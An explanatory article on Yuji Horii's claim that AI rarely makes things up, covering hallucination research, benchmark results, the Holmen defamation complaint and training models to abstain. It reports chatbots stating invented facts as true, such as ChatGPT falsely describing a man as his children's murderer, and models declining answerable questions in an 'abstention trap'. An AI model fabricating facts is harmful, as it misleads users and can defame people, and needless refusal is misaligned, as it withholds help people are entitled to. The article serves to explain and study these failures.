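# Yuji Horii's remark that AI "hardly ever makes things up"

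## What Horii said about AI making things up

Yuji Horii, the Japanese game designer, created Dragon Quest, a series of role-playing games that began in 1986. In an interview reported in English in August 2026, he told the Japanese games magazine Famitsu that AI is now smart enough to be fun, and that whatever he asks it, it "hardly ever makes things up". He laughed as he recalled asking an AI about himself "quite some time ago" and being told he was "a Nintendo employee". Many of his games run on Nintendo's consoles, but he does not work for Nintendo.

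The English wording comes from *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii says AI "hardly ever makes things up"*, published on 25 August by the games site GamesRadar+, which did its own translation. Horii was asked about Chatty Slimey (Oshaberi Slimey in Japanese), a companion in the online game Dragon Quest X that runs on Google's Gemini. He replied about AI in general and his own experience of asking it things, then returned to Slimey, which he thinks will make it easier for people to start using AI. So the remark is a user's impression, but he gave it while defending a feature that, according to GamesRadar+, had disappointed fans.

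He has a stake in that feature. His company, Armor Project, co-owns Dragon Quest with the publisher Square Enix, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii says he'd like to add an AI*, and Square Enix developed Slimey with Google. But he was enthusiastic about AI before the announcement. In November 2025, at G-Star, a games convention in South Korea, Horii said that he uses ChatGPT and praised how logically it handles "all sorts of consultations" (machine-translated). Slimey became public only in 2026, according to Automaton's *Dragon Quest creator wants AI game characters to feel like real "friends"* (2026). He may have known of the plan before that, but the August remark fits what he had been saying for most of a year.

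### The word "anymore"

The full sentence, in translation, is: "It doesn't matter what I ask it, it hardly ever makes things up [anymore]." The brackets show that the translator or editor added "anymore." Only that word makes the sentence a comparison with AI in the past as well as a description of how AI behaves now.

Horii was probably comparing AI now with AI in the past. The sentence before his remark includes "nowadays", the Nintendo story comes directly after it, and a little later he says of AI that "it's evolving". But AI can make things up less often than it used to and still do so fairly often. If a chatbot once gave false answers to half of someone's questions and now gives them to one in ten, it has improved a great deal, but few people would say that it hardly ever makes things up.

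The August headline kept the qualification "anymore", though outside the quotation marks. It had been dropped by 12 October, when Scott McCrae quoted Horii in GamesRadar+'s *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii continues his love affair with AI slop* as saying that AI "hardly ever makes things up". McCrae contrasted the claim with AI's reputation for making things up.

The other half of Horii's sentence, "It doesn't matter what I ask it," has had less attention. It means that the errors are rare on every subject he brings up. This is a much stronger claim than saying they are rare overall, since a chatbot could be reliable about cooking and history but hopeless about the careers of game designers.

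GamesRadar+ quotes Horii only in English and does not date the interview. A likely source is *堀井雄二氏『ドラクエ』の40年を語るスペシャルインタビュー*, a long interview published on Famitsu's website on 9 August 2026, in which Horii looks back over forty years of Dragon Quest, one numbered game at a time. Two days after the article on AI, the same GamesRadar+ writer, George Young, drew on a Famitsu interview again for *Dragon Quest's Yuji Horii realized his JRPG series was a "cultural phenomenon"*, in which Horii talks about the overnight queues for the third game and his worries about the fourth. The subject matter and timing suggest that both articles used the same interview, but do not confirm it. The date of Horii's remark is also unknown.

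"Makes things up" suggests invention, but Horii may have made a broader claim in Japanese. Japanese speakers often use *uso* for any untrue statement, whether or not it is a lie. If Horii used that word, he was saying that AI seldom tells him anything false, for whatever reason. The translation is accurate if he used a word closer to "invent".

### What the remark leaves open

Horii names no product, but he has had dealings with at least three. He was already using ChatGPT by the time of G-Star, as Zotomayor also reports in *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii is interested in finding ways to incorporate*, and he has dealt with Gemini through Slimey. In October 2026 he released *Interrogation Room Komiya*, a short mystery game that he had produced with Anthropic's Claude in "about 30 minutes", according to Ford (2026) in *Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii has unfortunately made a GenAI game*. The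 game came out after the August interview, so it is weak evidence of which product he had in mind then. ChatGPT seems most likely, but that is a guess. Even knowing the product would not tell us much about the model he meant, because companies keep replacing the model behind the name.

The old error is just as hard to date, since Horii says only that it happened "quite some time ago." Chatbots of this kind reached the general public with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the Nintendo answer was probably less than four years old when he told the story. Several generations of models came out in that time.

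How often Horii sees AI make things up also depends on what he asks it. At G-Star, the one use he specifically praised was consultation, in which people talk a problem over with the chatbot. Advice can be bad, but it seldom contains a false statement that the person asking could catch. When Horii has an AI write a detective game, it is supposed to invent things, so there are no facts about the world for it to get wrong. The question that produced the Nintendo answer was different, because who employs Horii is a matter of fact. Someone who mostly wants advice and stories will run into few made-up facts, whichever model he uses. Horii doesn't say how he divides his time between these uses.

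He also doesn't say whether he checks the AI's answers. He didn't need to check the Nintendo answer, since it was about him and he already knew the truth. For most other questions, he would have to look the answer up somewhere else.

### Horii's employers

Horii's biography shows how wrong the AI was. He came to Tokyo from Awaji Island in 1972 to study at Waseda University, where he joined the manga club and gradually began writing. He wrote a book of pranks, material for a hidden-camera television programme, and a newspaper column on campus life. In Shmuplations' *Yuji Horii* (2000), an English translation of a long career interview, he says he took six years to graduate and never went through the usual job hunt. He became a freelance writer instead.

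One of his clients was *Shonen Jump*, Shueisha's manga weekly. He was working there in the early 1980s when the software publisher Enix announced a contest for home-made games. Horii had taught himself to program on a cheap home computer, and he entered a tennis game. He attended the prize-giving both as one of the thirteen winners and as the reporter covering it for Shueisha. He told students of his old university in Waseda Weekly's *Life is your very own role-playing game* that he met Koichi Nakamura, the programmer with whom he later made Dragon Quest, at that ceremony.

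Enix released the tennis game and asked Horii for another, on any subject he liked. He made *The Portopia Serial Murder Case* (1983), a detective game that he wrote and programmed alone. Dragon Quest followed on 27 May 1986, after one or two other games. Horii was still writing for *Shonen Jump* then, and he wrote the magazine's articles introducing it. Enix merged with its rival Square in 2003 to form Square Enix. Horii, who has his own firm, Armor Project, has worked on every main Dragon Quest game before and since the merger.

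The phrase "a Nintendo employee" names the wrong company. "Employee" is also the wrong word for Horii's relationship to the company, since he built his career first as a freelancer and then through his own business.

Still, the answer was plausible. The first Dragon Quest ran on Nintendo's Famicom console, known outside Japan as the Nintendo Entertainment System, and the fifth was made for its successor, the Super Famicom. For the ninth, players carried their Nintendo DS handhelds around town to meet one another, and Horii told the Waseda students that this was the moment when the virtual world pushed into the real one. Nearly any account of his career mentions Nintendo. A person who knew only that Horii had made one of the most famous games on a Nintendo machine might well guess that Nintendo employed him, and the chatbot probably made the error for a similar reason. Because it was plausible,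 the error could have got past almost anyone except Horii and people who follow the games business.

### Inventing, being out of date, and copying a mistake

The term AI has an older meaning in Dragon Quest. In the fourth game, from 1990, the player could give companions general instructions, and the software picked each companion's moves in battle. GamesRadar+ describes this as one of the first AI systems in games. It could pick a bad move, but it could not give the player false information.

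A chatbot can make things up because it produces text on any subject. Its answers come from a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model builds an answer by predicting a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. The text it learned from is its *training data*, which is its only source of facts when it answers without looking anything up. A likely continuation is often true because much of what people write is true, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it.

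Researchers call it a *hallucination* when a model makes something up, that is, when it presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. GamesRadar+ writes that AI often gives users an answer even when it doesn't have the necessary information. The definition includes unsupported statements because a guess can be correct by luck. If a model has learned nothing about where Horii was born and writes "Awaji Island" anyway, the answer is correct, but the model has still made it up.

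Two other kinds of error look the same on the screen. One is outdated information. In November 2025 Horii became the first game designer to receive the Order of the Rising Sun, Gold Rays with Rosette, a Japanese state honour. If asked whether any game designer has received that honour, a model whose training data ended that summer will probably say no, which was still true when people wrote the text it learned from.

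The other is repeating a false source. GamesRadar+'s *Like Final Fantasy 7 Revelation boss, Dragon Quest creator Yuji Horii worries*, an article about live streaming from the same day as the one about AI, gives his name as "Yuri Horii" in its opening line. A model that learned the name only from that line would copy it accurately and still get it wrong. Sometimes it is unclear which source is false. Horii told his interviewer in 2000 that he bought his first computer at about 28 because of an article about plotting romance novels by computer. In the Waseda interview, he said he was 27 when he bought it and that the article was about microcomputers. A model could repeat either version and be faithful to Horii himself, the best source available.

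The Nintendo answer cannot have been out of date, because it was never true. The model either invented it or copied it from its training data. Horii describes it as invention, and he is probably right, but someone may well have carelessly called him a Nintendo designer on a web page, and the model could have picked up the phrase there. Finding out would require knowing which model he asked and searching its training data for the claim.

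## How an AI could call Horii a Nintendo employee

No transcript of Horii's exchange has been found, but the probable cause can be reconstructed from detailed research on how other models get facts about people wrong. This reconstruction assumes that the model answered from memory, as ChatGPT did when it first came out, rather than copying the claim from an inaccurate web page.

### Recalling a fact from memory

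When someone asks a chatbot who Yuji Horii works for, the language model behind it builds a new answer each time instead of looking up an entry on him. Training adjusts a huge number of internal values until the model predicts text well, and anything it has learned about Horii is spread across those values.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, traced this process in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. The model receives a name in pieces. Its early layers combine them at the position of the last piece, which then represents the whole name. In later layers, attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, pick out the requested attribute and carry it to the end of the question, where the model predicts the next word.

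An AI would associate Horii with Dragon Quest, and through it probably with Enix, the Famicom and Nintendo. These associations are correct, but the AI can turn a connection with Nintendo into a job there. The question makes this error more likely because it presupposes that Horii has an employer, and text that begins "Yuji Horii works for" nearly always goes on to name a company. The correct answer, Armor Project, probably appears in far less of the training data than Nintendo does.

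Square Enix would have been a better guess, and the model may have given it a high probability too. Chatbots usually pick at random among the likely continuations, weighted by probability, so Horii might have got a different answer if he had asked again.

### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

One explanation for the Nintendo answer is knowledge overshadowing, described in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). A question often sets several conditions. If one is much more common in the training data than the others, the model can give an answer that fits that condition but not the rest. The paper reports that this happens even when the training data contains only true statements. A model could therefore call Horii a Nintendo employee without having been trained on a web page that made the same mistake.

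*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a 2025 follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues, gives some examples. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" outweighed "singer". Qwen, a Chinese model, named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, as a very famous African researcher in machine learning. DeepSeek, another Chinese model, credited a paper with "scaling laws" in its title to Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws.

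Those are anecdotes, and nobody outside the companies can count how often each fact occurs in such models' training data. For their main experiment, the researchers therefore built their own training text from randomly chosen pieces. Its statements came in pairs that shared most of their wording but ended differently. An example from ordinary English is "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that has seen the first far more often may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The researchers made one statement in each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other, trained models from scratch on this text, and counted the mistakes.

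Their measure, R, is a ratio. Its top half is how often the model gives the common ending to the rarer prompt, which is an error. Its bottom half is how often the model gives that same ending to the common prompt, where it belongs. At R = 0 the rarer statement is safe, and at R = 1 the model treats the two prompts as if they were the same. The results fitted a simple formula:

R = α log(P / P₀)

P is the number of times the common statement appears for each appearance of the rarer one, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the set-up. Because of the logarithm, the increase in error depends on the factor by which P grows, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much error as going from 20:1 to 100:1. A model can therefore get a fact wrong even when the fact isn't especially rare, if a competing statement is several times as common.

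R also rose when the distinguishing words made up a smaller part of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one word in seven distinguishes the singer from the politician. Horii's case is similar. A great deal of text must connect famous games on Nintendo machines with Nintendo employees such as Shigeru Miyamoto, who created Mario. In a question about the maker of a famous Famicom game, only Horii's name points away from Nintendo. If the name loses its influence, the AI would call Horii a Nintendo employee, which would be correct for Miyamoto.

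This seems to carry over fairly well from artificial text to real models. The formula predicted error rates for models that the researchers then trained further on ordinary-language tasks, with an average relative error of 8.0%. They also found that more frequent facts tended to overshadow less frequent ones in Olmo, a model whose training data is public.

Larger models overshadowed more in these tests, because they compress what they learn more heavily and lose rare distinctions. This seems to conflict with Horii's sense that AI has improved. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and the trend may not continue at larger sizes. If it does, size alone cannot explain why Horii now sees fewer errors, and something else about newer chatbots must have offset the extra overshadowing.

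There is also evidence that models don't simply favor the more famous answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as the candidate answers, and ranked the scientists' fame by the length of their pages and the number of views and external links. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two. Perhaps a model has learned enough about a famous scientist to rule that person out. If so, Nintendo's fame would not by itself have produced the error. A more likely cause is the close and frequent association between Nintendo, Dragon Quest and the people who made famous games.

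### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Overshadowing may explain why the model picked Nintendo, but the model could have declined to answer. Companies usually give their chatbots some training in saying "I don't know", which raises the question of why that training works when the chatbot is asked about some people but fails for others.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives part of the explanation, based on experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. By default, signals inside the model lead it to say "I can't answer that", and it answers only if something, such as a familiar name, switches them off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, signals for a known name suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise,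 it declined. The researchers then artificially switched on the "known answer" signals, and the model claimed that Batkin plays chess.

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model never learned the fact the question asks for. The model then produces something plausible. The researchers saw this happen without interfering with the model. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name one with confidence.

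In both the Karpathy and Horii answers, the model gave a famous name from the right field but got the person's connection to it wrong.

Ferrando's group had found a similar mechanism a few months earlier using a different method. They counted a name as known if Gemma 2 got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then found patterns in the model's internal activity that appeared almost only with known names or almost only with unknown ones. The same patterns distinguished the two groups for players, films, cities and songs. The "unknown" pattern appeared for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and for an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

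To test whether these patterns affected the answers, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened them and asked the smallest Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model refuse almost every time, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1, so the simple on-off explanation fits the smallest model best. Anthropic also says that its own method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts.

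This suggests that Horii's fame worked against him. The model might have answered "I don't know" about an unknown designer, but Horii's name was familiar enough to prompt an answer even though the details of his employment were too unfamiliar for it to be correct. Overshadowing would then explain the answer it gave. An early chatbot may have needed less recognition to answer, however. Developers have mostly ranked models by accuracy, which rewards a guess over an honest refusal, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

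### How often models get people wrong

Tests of this kind often use biographies, because they consist of specific claims that someone can check. *FActScore* (2023) had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into single claims and checked them against Wikipedia, which supported 42.5% of the claims from OpenAI's InstructGPT and 58.3% and 71.5% of those from the other two systems. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. Even so, in the period when Horii may have encountered his error, a biography by an AI could easily contain several false statements.

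Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025, OpenAI's newer models did worse than o1 on PersonQA, the company's own test about people. Willison's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* quotes OpenAI's description of the test as "an evaluation that aims to elicit hallucinations". The model o1 gave false answers to 16% of the questions, its successor o3 to 33%, and the smaller o4-mini to 48%, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Someone who switched from o1 to o3 that spring and asked about people would have had reason to say the opposite of what Horii said.

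A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much lower error rates. The company reused the biography requests from the 2023 test and had o3 list the claims in each answer and check them on the web. Without web access, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering got 3.7% of its claims wrong, compared with 24.2% for o3, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With web search, the newer model's rate fell to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. These rates count claims rather than whole answers, so a biography with fifty claims would still contain about two errors at 3.7%.

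OpenAI's figures are relevant because Horii has said he uses ChatGPT, as Zotomayor reported. A regular user could notice a drop of that size, which happened in August 2025, a year before his remark appeared in English.

Papers from 2026 give higher error rates, partly because they ask harder questions and often test older models. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without letting it look anything up. On English questions about relations between people and organisations, a type that includes "Who does Horii work for?", it answered 31.7% wrongly and 65.8% correctly, and declined the other 2.5%. Confusing related things with similar names caused 34% of its errors across all question types, more than any other cause.

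A model's accuracy also depends on the kind of fact. *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) had a model fill in details about philosophers and checked them against two public databases, Wikidata and DBpedia. The share of values found in neither database was 40.4% for citizenship, 73.1% for dates of death and 89.6% for the people a philosopher had influenced. The last figure surely overstates the errors, because influence is a matter of opinion and the databases are incomplete. These problems affect dates of death much less. A model can evidently get someone's citizenship right and the next detail wrong.

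Newer models do not always decline to answer more often. In 2026 Anthropic reported that, on factual questions answered from memory, its model Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. A user might find the newer model better or worse, depending on which questions they ask.

### How fame changes the error rate

Models learn more about subjects that people write about more, and make fewer errors about them. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked three models who wrote particular academic papers, and calculated what share of the names each model gave were invented. For all three models, that share was lower for papers with more citations. GPT-4o alone answered for 9,108 papers, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Citations measure the paper's fame, though, and a little-known researcher can have one famous paper.

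For the size of the effect, the best recent numbers concern things rather than people. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had models write about rivers, natural disasters and cars, and scored how factual the texts were on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Subject | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | range over all three | 0.74–0.88 | 0.50–0.63 |
| Llama | rivers | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Llama | disasters | 0.72 | 0.43 |
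| Llama | cars | 0.53 | 0.32 |

GPT-5 handles rare subjects better than Llama, but its best score on them is still below its worst score on popular ones. The pattern may be different for questions about people than for those about rivers, because a model can refuse to answer about an unfamiliar name, which is not an error.

All the models in that test were less factual in Chinese than in English. In *FactNet*, GPT-4o got 22.4% of the questions it attempted wrong in the best of three groups of languages, and 44.1% in the worst. Horii presumably asks his questions in Japanese, so English tests may overstate the accuracy of the answers he gets.

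What Horii asks about does matter, at least for models up to GPT-5, although he said it doesn't. If he asks about famous games, large companies and well-known places, "hardly ever" could fairly describe what he sees. Someone who asked the same model about minor rivers would see many more errors. An AI also got Horii's employer wrong, even though he must be among the world's better-documented game designers.

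### A false story about a private person

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he "gained attention due to a tragic event", the deaths of two boys, aged 7 and 10, in a pond near their home in Trondheim. ChatGPT described the boys as his sons, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. It also claimed that he had murdered them, had tried to kill a third son and was a convicted criminal. None of this had happened. But ChatGPT gave the correct home town and the correct number and sex of his children, as Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reported.

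Here too the cause has to be inferred. Most people introduced by full name in published text have done something newsworthy, so a model describing a stranger may well begin by saying that he attracted attention. Once it has written "due to a tragic event", the likely next words describe a tragedy, and the model will produce a detailed one by predicting them.

Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a case closer to Horii's. ChatGPT called a journalist a criminal because it mixed him up with the trials he had spent years covering. It had picked up a real association but got the relationship wrong. The journalist suffered the more harmful error mostly because his name happened to appear in print beside murderers' names, while Horii's appears beside Nintendo's.

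Horii could laugh at the answer because he knew it was false, it didn't make him look bad, and anyone in doubt could quickly look up his career. Holmen also knew the answer about him was false, but a stranger would not, and its correct details about his family would have made it more convincing. In a press statement that Heise quoted, Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it.

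The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for Holmen with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. It argued that OpenAI had broken the European rule that personal data must be accurate, and it wants the authority to make the company delete the false output and adjust its model. Strictly deleting the output may be hard, because a model holds no separate record of Holmen to erase. Heise reports that in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

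According to the BBC, OpenAI says the answer came from an earlier version of ChatGPT. The chatbot no longer repeats the story, which noyb attributes to its use of web search. The complaint was still pending in late November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as the lead authority, and the last step noyb lists is an update from the commission on 30 June 2025.

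## Why models guess, and how they are trained to say they do not know

ChatGPT could have told Holmen that it had no information about him, and an AI could have told Horii that it wasn't sure who employed him. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, tries to explain why models so often guess instead. The paper argues that the first stage of training makes some false answers unavoidable, and that guessing persists because developers judge models on tests that reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026.

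### Facts that appear only once

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers call the result a base model. It seldom misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training data, but no pattern would let it predict a stranger's birthday. OpenAI compares the problem to labelling photographs of pets. A program can learn from labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels give each pet's birthday instead, even the best program will keep getting the birthdays of new pets wrong.

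The four researchers tried this by asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, and none was in autumn, when his birthday falls.

The paper estimates how many such facts a base model will lack by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Suppose the data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. If one statement in five introduces somebody new, the data has probably missed many more people altogether. Alan Turing estimated that the chance of the next item being new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once. So if users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern a birthday the model never saw. The model may remember all 200 birthdays it saw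 once, but it fails on the ones it never saw, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

In symbols, the result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this inequality, err is the share of the base model's output that is false, and sr, the singleton rate, is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. E is the number of wrong answers available for a question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training statements. The inequality holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 1,000 training statements, the third term is larger than 1, so the formula gives no lower bound on err above zero. With a billion, the second and third terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% gives a lower bound of about 19% minus δ.

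The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The paper uses only a weak version of this. For all the statements the model rates as fairly likely, taken together, δ is the difference between how often they turn up in the model's output and how often they turn up in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict text better if those probabilities were scaled up or down.

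Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the lower limit on the error rate, because the theory already includes such examples and counts declining to answer as a valid response. Roughly speaking, a base model imitates both how often people answer such questions and how they answer them.

The birthday result is a special case of a broader theorem. The theorem considers a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and uses the model to sort them by classing a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The paper proves that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this sorting task, minus two correction terms that are small for facts like birthdays. A model that cannot tell false birthdays from true ones will therefore also write false birthdays.

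### How far this applies to Horii's employer

The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real training data contains some, so real base models should exceed the minimum error rate it gives. The proof also assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in training. Birthdays fit these assumptions fairly well, but employers don't, because a model can make an informed guess about where a game designer works.

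A 2024 version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, needed another assumption. *Innovation* (2026) explains that without it, the minimum hallucination rate disappeared once the training data grew large enough, which might suggest that more text would cure hallucination. Kalai and Vempala therefore assumed that facts are "regular", which means roughly that no unseen statement is far more likely to be true than the others. Horii's employer doesn't fit this assumption either, since a handful of companies are much more likely than the rest.

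His career is also well documented, so facts about it must appear in the training data many times. The floor therefore explains little about the Nintendo answer. Invented academic references, which Kalai and colleagues discuss, are a closer parallel. Web pages, CVs and other articles all mention a published article, so few articles should be singletons, but models are notorious for making references up. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This fits the overshadowing explanation of the Nintendo answer.

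The floor applies only to base models. Chatbots go through further training, which could teach them to say they don't know whenever they lack the answer.

### Why tests reward a guess

Developers compare versions of a model by testing them, and most of the popular tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore never raises its score by declining to answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model is 40% sure that Horii works for Nintendo. It would score 0.4 points on average by guessing and 0 by declining. Guessing would still score higher on average if the model were only 1% sure.

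The researchers propose taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Declining still scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, its average score from answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. When t is 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and the guess about Nintendo earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The model should decline. Other thresholds work out as follows:

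| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score when 40% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

This assumes the model's confidence is accurate. A model that was wrongly 80% sure the answer was Nintendo would give that answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose three points.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the American SAT once used them. The paper adds the proposal that each question should state the penalty, which the *Nature* version calls an open rubric. Students who know how wrong answers are marked can decide when to guess, and a model could do the same. The researchers also want the well-known tests to adopt such rubrics, because a few specialised tests of hallucination have little influence compared with the scores that companies advertise.

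"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a grader marks replies from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an honest "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

OpenAI illustrated the problem in 2025 with two of its own models. The test was SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as the years in which the Mexican politician Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The percentages are shares of all questions:

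| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would average −0.51 and the newer model −0.04, while a program that declined every question would score 0. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

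When Kalai and colleagues later reran the test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong under ordinary conditions, and declined the rest. They then told it that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess. It now got 21.8% right, more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction, and 76.7% wrong. For every 100 questions, it answered about 62 more, which added roughly 6 correct answers and 56 wrong ones. So by declining questions, GPT-5-mini had mostly avoided wrong answers and missed few correct ones.

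A user who moved from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini would have seen far fewer made-up facts, even though the newer model answered about as many questions correctly. A change like this could partly explain Horii's impression. But he would then also have seen many more refusals, at least on questions as obscure as these, and he doesn't mention any.

There were earlier signs of the same change. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer working on an answer, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It suggested that the extra reasoning might help them recognise when they didn't know. Reasoning can't be enough by itself, because o4-mini also reasons before answering and hardly ever declined.

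### Teaching a model to decline

In one method, a developer asks the model questions with known answers, usually several times each, and sorts the questions by how often the model gets them right. The developer then trains the model to give the correct answer to the questions it gets right often enough and to say "I don't know" to the others.

The examples have to match what that particular model has learned. The model learns to withhold facts if the developer attaches "I don't know" to questions it could have answered, and it may learn to guess if the developer supplies correct answers it had no way of knowing. A 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, which OpenAI's paper cites, provides some evidence of the second danger. Training a model on new facts lowered its hallucination rate at first and raised it later.

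The other main method is reinforcement learning. The model tries out answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A common scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 point, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Training doesn't require anyone to measure the model's confidence directly. If the model keeps losing points on questions about obscure birthdays, it learns to decline similar questions.

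#### Declining too much

Training a model to say it does not know can make it refuse questions it could have answered. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen when the rewards stay fixed. Early in training most attempts fail, so declining scores better than trying. The model then declines so often that it stops producing the correct answers it could have learned from. The paper calls this an "abstention trap" and describes it as irreversible.

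Developers can adjust how much a model is rewarded for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on several models and found that this reward directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. Someone still has to decide how many correct answers to give up for fewer hallucinations.

#### One model for every threshold

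A fixed penalty also sets a single threshold, but someone playing a quiz and someone checking a drug dose would want different ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) started from Kalai's scoring formula and trained one model to follow whatever threshold the user states.

An earlier group had tried this and failed, because their model declined about equally often whatever the threshold. He and colleagues traced the failure mainly to a step in the training method. For each group of answers to the same question, the method subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model declines in half the answers and is wrong in the other half. The scores are 0 and −1 at a threshold of 0.5, and 0 and −9 at 0.9. Both pairs become +1 and −1 after this adjustment, so the model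 gets the same signal at both thresholds.

The researchers dropped the division. Without it, the heavy penalties at high thresholds could outweigh everything else, so the researchers gradually shrank the scores at those thresholds as training went on. They shrank all the scores at a given threshold by the same factor, so this did not change the point at which answering is expected to score better than not answering.

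They tested a small Qwen model on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still well short of the 0.9 threshold, at which the user is asking for answers that are right at least 90% of the time.

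#### Estimating confidence

A developer can also estimate a model's confidence outside the training process, using the probabilities that a base model gives to its answers. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right, but such training can make the probabilities less accurate. The internal signals for known and unknown names may also help.

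Kalai and colleagues used a simpler check on four models that were already trained. They had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood. If not, the model declined. The table gives shares of all questions before and after the check. The wrong shares are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point:

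| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
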